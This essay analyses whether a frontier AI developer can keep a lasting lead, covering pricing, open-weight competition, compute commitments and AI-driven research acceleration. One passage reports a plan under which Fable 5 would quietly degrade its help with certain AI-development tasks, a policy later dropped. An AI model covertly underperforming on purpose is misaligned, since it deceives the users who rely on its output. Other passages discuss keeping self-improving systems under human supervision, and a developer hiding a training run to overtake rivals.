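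Rival models mostly match each other in general ability, but less so on particular jobs. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same ECI score in late November, and Moonshot's best open-weight model was two to three months behind. But Forlini quotes an early tester who "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and wouldn't recommend it over Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, though he was impressed by how it operates a computer. Someone who only writes software can therefore find that two models with the same average score are far from interchangeable.

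**Switching between developers is easy**, and the evidence for this is strong for firms that buy tokens. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that software that sends each request to the most suitable model is now a standard feature of coding tools, data platforms and expense management. Using several developers' models at once, or multi-homing, makes switching easier because the contracts and accounts are already in place. In October, at least half of Ramp's paying firms were still paying both Anthropic and OpenAI.

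David Zhu, who runs the sales-software startup Reevo, told the Journal that his company was moving from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. He cited cost and a wish to depend less on any one developer, and said he might change his mind again.

Switching is harder for a company that has built its agents on one developer's platform, because it would have to rebuild them to move. Most users of OpenAI's agent software in Marshall's survey had built theirs that way. Customers who can switch easily may still stay. Anthropic's customers of a year ago were mostly free to leave, but they now pay it about nine times as much.

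Token prices are falling. The average price that Ramp's customers pay for a million tokens dropped 41% between March and early September, from $1.15 to $0.68, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. It fell another 21% in October. Ornn's index of what customers pay for Anthropic's tokens fell from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 a few weeks later, 许 reports. Ornn's figure for OpenAI was $0.45.

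Part of the fall in the average price came from customers moving to smaller models. Frontier models' share of the tokens that Ramp's customers use fell from 53% to 45%. In September those models took 67.7% of the spending. If both figures define frontier models the same way, a frontier token costs about 2.6 times as much as any other. At that ratio, the move to cheaper models would lower the average price by about 7%. The rest of the 41% fall must come from lower prices for each kind of model.

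Customers have responded to lower token prices by using more, but total spending has grown little. Kharazian found that spending rose 1.65% in October while the price per token fell 21%, so usage must have grown by about 29%.

Costs are falling along with prices, so prices may still be well above cost. By a16z's estimate, which Nicolas cites, a given level of performance gets about ten times cheaper every year. Matching GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and six cents in 2024. Gross margin, the share of revenue a developer keeps after paying to run its models, shows how far prices are above cost. Anthropic's filing shows $4.8 billion in cost of revenue on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, a gross margin of about 85%. An analyst who also counted payments to cloud partners and the compute for free users got about 65%. Both figures are far above the near-zero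 margin that would result if prices had fallen to cost. Gross margin leaves out training costs, though, so a developer with a high one can still lose money.

### Open-weight models and the price of being in front

Open-weight models are the best test of the argument, since anyone can host them and competition should drive their price down to cost. According to Menlo Ventures, they account for 19% of business usage and 4% of business spending. On OpenRouter, where buyers are more willing to experiment, Nicolas puts the open-weight share of paid tokens at 32% in January 2026 and 70% in October.

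| OpenRouter, paid traffic | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a million tokens, closed models | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Price of a million tokens, open-weight models | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Closed price as a multiple of open | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Open-weight share of tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Open-weight share of spending | About 10% | 28% |

The January share of spending is calculated from the prices and token shares. The same calculation for October gives 27%, close to the 28% that Nicolas reports.

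Nicolas accepts that any single model is replaceable and that its advantage lasts three or four months, but he thinks the memo's critics are wrong about the companies that make the models. By his count, Anthropic and OpenAI each release a new top model about every eight weeks, so by the time an open-weight model catches up with one of theirs, a better one is on sale. He argues that customers keep paying a premium for whichever model is in front.

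A fair amount of evidence supports him. In October, buyers paid six times as much for closed models, even though they could have switched to a cheaper substitute by changing one setting. Anthropic and OpenAI together received 86% of API spending in Menlo's latest survey, up from 67% in its 2025 report. Anthropic took in more than any rival in July although its tokens cost the most, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. Google's shrinking share of API spending is also consistent with his view, since Google had gone seven months without a new top model.

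The price multiple of closed over open models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares averages over everything people bought, and the mix changed during the year. If buyers of open-weight models moved to smaller ones, the average open price would fall and the multiple would rise, even if no closed model became more desirable. Closed models' share of spending also fell from about 90% to 72% while their premium was widening.

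Prices for frontier models are falling as well. Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than it did for the previous version. Patience (2026) offers a reason in *Edition 15*. Open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge, even without winning much of the market. A buyer who could run Kimi K3 for a fraction of the price has a strong negotiating position even if it never does. Menlo's 4% therefore understates how much open-weight models matter to Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's July price cuts, which came three days after Kimi K3's release, fit this explanation, though the timing could be a coincidence.

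Fable 5's poor sales in July also count against a strong version of Nicolas's claim. The model had the highest ECI score, yet customers mostly bought Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol instead. They seem to pay extra for a model from the top group, but not necessarily for the best one in it. Kharazian's category of frontier models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of token spending in October, slightly more than in September, and the two companies that make these models compete for shares of that spending.

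That premium may be harder to keep as AI spreads beyond programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from a peak in the summer. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to prefer fast, cheap models, since answering a question about a late parcel rarely needs the most capable one.

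## What could turn a lead into a lasting one

Since Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, no developer has stayed first on the ECI for much more than seven months. A lead would last longer if being ahead helped a developer progress faster, for example by bringing in money for more compute or by giving its researchers better tools. Economists have studied such races since the early 1980s, and their conclusions about whether the leader stays ahead depend on a few assumptions.

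### What economists' models of races predict

In 1983 Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole published a model of a patent race in which firms pay to build up knowledge, and the first to have enough wins the whole prize. If research is predictable and each firm can see the other's progress, even a tiny head start decides the race. The leader can answer any effort by the follower and still finish first, so the follower quits. The follower stays in only if it has a real chance of jumping ahead before the leader can react, perhaps because discoveries depend partly on luck.

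In 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled a similar race but made progress depend partly on chance. Neither firm knows how far its spending will take it, so the follower keeps trying. Both firms spend most when they are level, but once one is ahead it spends more than the other, so a lead that opens by luck tends to grow.

Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers reached a different result in 2001 with a model in which the race has no finishing line. Firms sell products year after year, and their profits depend on the size of the lead. Firms that are level do a lot of research to escape competition with each other. A firm far ahead already earns most of what it can, so it does less research, and the follower catches up through research and imitation.

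| Assumption | A lead tends to grow if | Firms tend to stay close if | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | One winner takes a single prize | Firms earn profits every year | Yearly sales so far |
| Learning from the leader | Followers can't copy | Followers imitate | Followers copy a lot within months |
| Money for followers | They must expect to win it back soon | Someone else pays for years | Parent companies and investors pay |
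| The leader's next step | Being ahead makes it easier | Being ahead makes it less valuable | Disputed |

Frontier AI mostly fits the column in which firms stay close. The last row is the one that could change, because a developer whose models speed up its own research would find each step easier.

### An illustrative model

Suppose the leader is *x* points ahead of a follower on the ECI, and the gap changes at the rate

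change in *x* per year = (a − b) *x*

The advantage that a lead feeds back, *a*, is the number of points a year that each point of lead adds to the leader's progress relative to the follower's. The speed of imitation, *b*, is the number of points a year that copying removes from the lead for each point of lead. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the model.

With *b* = 2 and *a* = 1.2 per year, the gap shrinks at a rate of 0.8 per year and halves in about ten months, for example from five points to 2.5. If *a* rises to 2.4 while *b* stays at 2, the gap grows at a rate of 0.4 per year and doubles in about 21 months. In this model, whether a lead grows or shrinks depends only on whether *a* is larger than *b*, not on the size of the lead.

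The equation leaves out two important things. It doesn't allow the follower to pass the leader, although first place has changed hands ten times. It also omits the jumps of several points that come with new AI models, and a single good release can reverse a small gap.

A leader may also have a standing advantage, such as a bigger budget, that adds a fixed number of points each year regardless of the size of the gap. If it adds four points a year, the gap settles at 4 / (b − a), which is five points when *a* is 1.2 and ten points when *a* is 1.6. Stronger feedback could therefore double the usual gap long before any lead became permanent.

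### Revenue and compute

A developer with better models may earn more, buy more compute and train a still better model. Recent history offers little support for this theory. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times as large in 2025, but Anthropic's overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. Outside investors paid for most of Anthropic's compute during this period.

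Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans are also too similar for compute to separate them by much. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion and OpenAI about $750 billion. If each company's compute were proportional to its commitments and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the lag formula would put OpenAI less than a month behind.

Both totals are spread over many years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule after a later amendment to the prospectus. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Its third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, slightly less than it owes for the 12 months to September 2027.

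Part of this capacity may never arrive. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, depends on conditions or can be terminated. Some suppliers still have to borrow the money for the chips and buildings. However, the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

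A successful developer can't simply turn sales into compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile for growth. If it bought only enough for that scenario, demand would exceed its long-term capacity about nine times out of ten.

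In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, or 29% of its revenue, on short-term compute to fill such a shortage. According to Rijo, its $567 million operating loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The business is therefore healthier than the loss suggests, but it produces far less surplus than it would need to outspend competitors.

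For now, success helps a developer pay for compute mainly by attracting investors. Anthropic sold 801 million of the 825 million shares offered in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so nearly all of the proceeds went to the company rather than to earlier shareholders. It raised $119.5 billion in November, which would cover about 20 months of compute at next year's rate. A developer that had just had a bad year would probably have raised much less.

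But several rivals don't depend on their own models' success. Google's search business earns about as much in a quarter as Anthropic would in a year at its third-quarter rate. In October, Meta was seeking up to $95 billion through a share offering to finance AI, Radar Digital reported. Anthropic also pays some of its revenue to competitors' parent companies through its compute contracts with SpaceX and Google.

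### Data and staff

A popular model also produces data. Users' corrections and abandoned tasks show the developer where the model fails, so a developer with many users could learn faster than one with few. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from early in the year, ranked five American developers on several inputs. Google came first on data because of Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and Meta came second. Anthropic came last on data but first on model quality, so FutureSearch concluded that data matters less than people think.

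Events since then mostly support that conclusion. Google's data didn't stop it from falling eight months behind by August. But FutureSearch was comparing data of every kind, and records of agents doing real work may be worth more than a large collection of emails. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most records of agents doing programming work. The advantage this gives them is limited, because business contracts often forbid training on customers' material, and followers can obtain some of the same knowledge by distillation.

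Researchers may also prefer to join the developer that is winning, which would reinforce its lead. FutureSearch ranked Anthropic first for talent, with the lowest attrition, and called OpenAI's loss of staff its most underappreciated risk. OpenAI still regained first place that September. xAI is a better example of this feedback, but in the downward direction, as it has weak models and is losing researchers.

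Success could also help a developer attract staff by letting it pay more. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to 虎嗅网. A company that earns that much per person can match almost any salary offer, but so can Google and Meta.

### The argument from automated research

The most serious case for a permanent lead rests on AI that does AI research. In its strongest form, recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains its own successor. The argument has four premises:

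1. AI can do a large and growing share of the work of building AI.
2. That work is what limits the pace of progress, so automating it speeds progress up.
3. Faster progress produces better models, which speed up research further.
4. Rivals can't match the speed-up, or make up for it in another way, before the gap is too wide to close.

The first three premises are compatible with close competition. If every developer speeds up equally, their order stays the same and the lags between them shrink, because under the lag formula, doubling everyone's growth rate halves the lag in months for a given compute advantage.

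FutureSearch accepted all four. It argued that the developer with the best research loop would win, so it predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026, even though it ranked the company last on compute. The forecast was partly right, since as of early December Anthropic is level with OpenAI but not ahead of it.

In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October prospectus, "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the same phrase for a future in which Claude continuously improves itself.

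The company went further in an amendment on November 2, writing that internal estimates and its expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, adds that Anthropic has not classified any current model as meeting that definition. The company also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a large speed-up in its research in time, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

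These statements are weaker evidence than measurements, and it is unclear how much weight they deserve. IT之家 says they may be marketing, since a prospectus exists to sell shares. But Anthropic placed them among the risk factors, where companies list whatever might go wrong so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. Lawyers have an incentive to include even remote risks there.

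### How much faster research has become

Most of the published measurements come from inside Anthropic. All but the last row of the table are the company's own figures.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Counts quantity, not value |
| Staff estimates of their own output with AI, March 2026 | About 4 times as much (median of 130 people) | People judge their own speed badly |
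| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, 52-fold in April 2026 | Fixed goal and plenty of slack in the starting code |
| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher took | 51% of cases in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Uses only moments when the researcher had gone wrong |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025, estimated by METR | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Benchmarks have clear answers, and real research often doesn't |

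The figures are smaller for measures closer to a finished model. Anthropic itself writes that eightfold almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Staff estimates deserve caution too. In METR's 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when in fact they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

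As a control for its test of research judgment, Anthropic also collected 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a good one. The models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of these cases. Claude is getting good at rescuing a session that has gone off course, but that skill falls far short of choosing what to study.

Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

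METR's study is the best outside evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They used the company's internal version of the ECI. Their estimated speedup of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When they included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

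METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

In an August document, Anthropic gave a slightly lower estimate, writing that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an implied factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

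The difference between eight times as much code and less than twice the pace is what Amdahl's law would predict. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is 80% of METR's measured increase, by making part of the work eight times as fast. That part would be about 48% of the total. Making it infinitely fast would raise the pace only to about 1.9 times the old rate. To reach 3.3 times, AI would have to make 80% of the work eight times as fast.

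Anthropic has run into one limit of this kind, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It has begun to automate review too. In a test on past changes, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of its website. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, so the share of work that AI can speed up may still be rising.

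### From faster research to a lasting lead

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of *a* from automated research alone. Suppose Anthropic's earlier pace was 14 ECI points a year, like that of reasoning models generally. A pace 1.9 times as high, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, means AI added about ten points a year. Between November 2025 and November 2026 Anthropic's best score rose from 150 to about 174, so it averaged about 12 points above its starting level. Each additional point of capability therefore seems to have added about 0.8 points a year to the pace.

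If a rival's own models help it at the same rate, a lead would double about every ten months without imitation. For the lead to shrink instead, imitation alone would have to halve it in less than ten months. Followers have matched the first model of each recent era within five to nine months. If copying alone halves a gap every five months, *b* is about 1.7, twice the estimate of *a*, and gaps still close.

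The estimate is sensitive to the 1.9 figure. Replacing it with METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives values of *a* from 0.1 to 1.8, so automated research might be a minor help to the leader or might already be about as strong as imitation. A second year of data, with the loop further along, would narrow this range more than any refinement of the first year's data.

So far Anthropic's speed-up has not produced a lead. Opus 4.5 was about three points behind Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and a year later Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the top. The top score rose by about 21 points over those 12 months, roughly one and a half times the earlier pace and close to the 1.4 times that METR found for all developers together. Anthropic's competitors must therefore have sped up too. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*,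 and the Japanese company Sakana AI has set up a research group devoted to it.

Rivals can also buy access to the leader's models and use them for AI research, however capable their own models are. The leader's advantage is then only the gap between its unreleased models and the ones it sells. Anthropic tried to withhold some of this help when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It announced that the model would quietly become less effective at certain kinds of AI development, through changes to prompts or to the model's internal workings, and expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers.

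Developers can keep methods secret more easily than they can deliberately weaken a product. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, the details of how Anthropic automates research are worth copying, and a leak or the departure of a few employees could shorten its lead.

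### Objections to the argument

Limited compute is the strongest reason to doubt that the loop will run away. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, points to "data and compute bottlenecks". An agent can write a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each still has to run on chips. Anthropic concedes that once research is fully automatic, its pace would depend on how much compute is available and on finding more efficient methods. Google might then gain more from automation than Anthropic, because it has more chips to run experiments on.

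This objection still allows a large speed-up before the limit. Better agents can choose more useful experiments, stop failing ones early and make the code run faster, which amounts to having more compute. The 52-fold result on the small training program is an extreme example, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the gain on a real training run.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus raises a different objection in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, arguing that faster coding is a useful tool but that reaching general intelligence will require new ideas. The biggest jump on the ECI gives his argument some support, since it came from a new idea, OpenAI's reasoning models. A developer that is behind can come up with a new idea, and that can quickly erase a leader's advantage in routine research.

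Anthropic replies that such ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Both views may be right. A developer that is better at this routine work would lead for longer between breakthroughs, and might also be the quickest to copy the next one.

Some observers expect the process to take longer. Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, thinks it will be "a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and the policy researcher Miles Brundage is also less convinced than many of his colleagues. Neither cites a measurement, and both commented before METR reported that the speed-up was already substantial.

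A slow process would favor rich followers. Suppose automated research gives the leader a threefold advantage in effective compute over two years. A rich competitor could cancel much of that by spending three times as much on chips, if it could get them. If the same advantage appeared in two months, extra spending would not help in time, because data centers take longer than that to build. The fourth premise therefore depends on how quickly the process in the third one happens.

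Anthropic may also choose not to automate AI development completely. It told investors that it doesn't expect Claude to be able to design and build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision, and it is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control, according to Hunt. A less scrupulous competitor could in principle overtake it by removing that supervision. Anthropic also faces growing pressure from critics. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes a statement in which Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI called for curbs on the company's influence. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while promoting it to investors as its "competitive advantage".

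### Holding back the strongest models

Developers sometimes delay releasing a finished model, and the effect on a lead depends on what they do with it. Anthropic probably finished Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable. At a pace of 14 to 21 points a year, the frontier would advance four to seven points in that time. No company has taken first place from another by a larger margin since GPT-4.

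During such a delay, the developer's staff can use the model. Anthropic polled its researchers about their output with Mythos Preview in March 2026, a month before it announced the model. If the four-times figure was even half right, those weeks were valuable. Meanwhile, outsiders couldn't distill the model or study its answers. In the simple model, delaying a release lowers *b* and may raise *a*.

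A model that is not for sale earns little. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, to find flaws in important software. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Meanwhile, rivals sold their own best models to everyone. A developer that depends on revenue or investors' enthusiasm can't withhold its best model from general sale for long, while Google could do so more easily.

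Safety policies can also delay a leader, and competition weakens these policies. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its models' abilities got too far ahead of its safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

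Anthropic writes that if one company paused alone, the pause would change which company leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify. But a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

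The argument depends on a lost lead being hard to regain, but OpenAI has repeatedly regained the lead after losing it. Fear of losing the lead makes more sense for a developer that expects automated research to make the next one harder to win back.

### Government controls

Governments can take away a lead faster than a competitor can. In June 2026, just after Fable 5 took first place, a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its top models. The order lasted 19 days, more than a third as long as the median lead for a single model since 2024. Fable 5 remained first on Epoch AI's index during that time, but customers couldn't buy it.

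If a control makes every American developer wait a month before releasing a model, their order stays the same, but developers elsewhere get an extra month to catch up with the models on sale. The American developers' own researchers also get an extra month with models that nobody outside their companies can use.

Export controls on chips can lengthen a lead by slowing the follower. If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag formula implies that halving a follower's effective compute adds about three and a half months to its lag. Export controls may be the most reliable way to lengthen the lead of American developers over Chinese ones, although smuggling, chips rented abroad and distillation all reduce their effect. They don't help Anthropic, OpenAI or Google pull ahead of one another. If automated research makes compute the main limit on progress, the controls would matter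 more, because the follower would lack chips for experiments as well as for training.

Courts might also intervene. EconoTimes reported that California nonprofits sued five groups of developers in November 2026. The nonprofits want a court to bar the developers from building or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own. If the court agreed, the ranking of those five groups would stay roughly as it was on the day of the ruling. Developers outside the case, including every open-weight developer in China, could keep going until they caught up.
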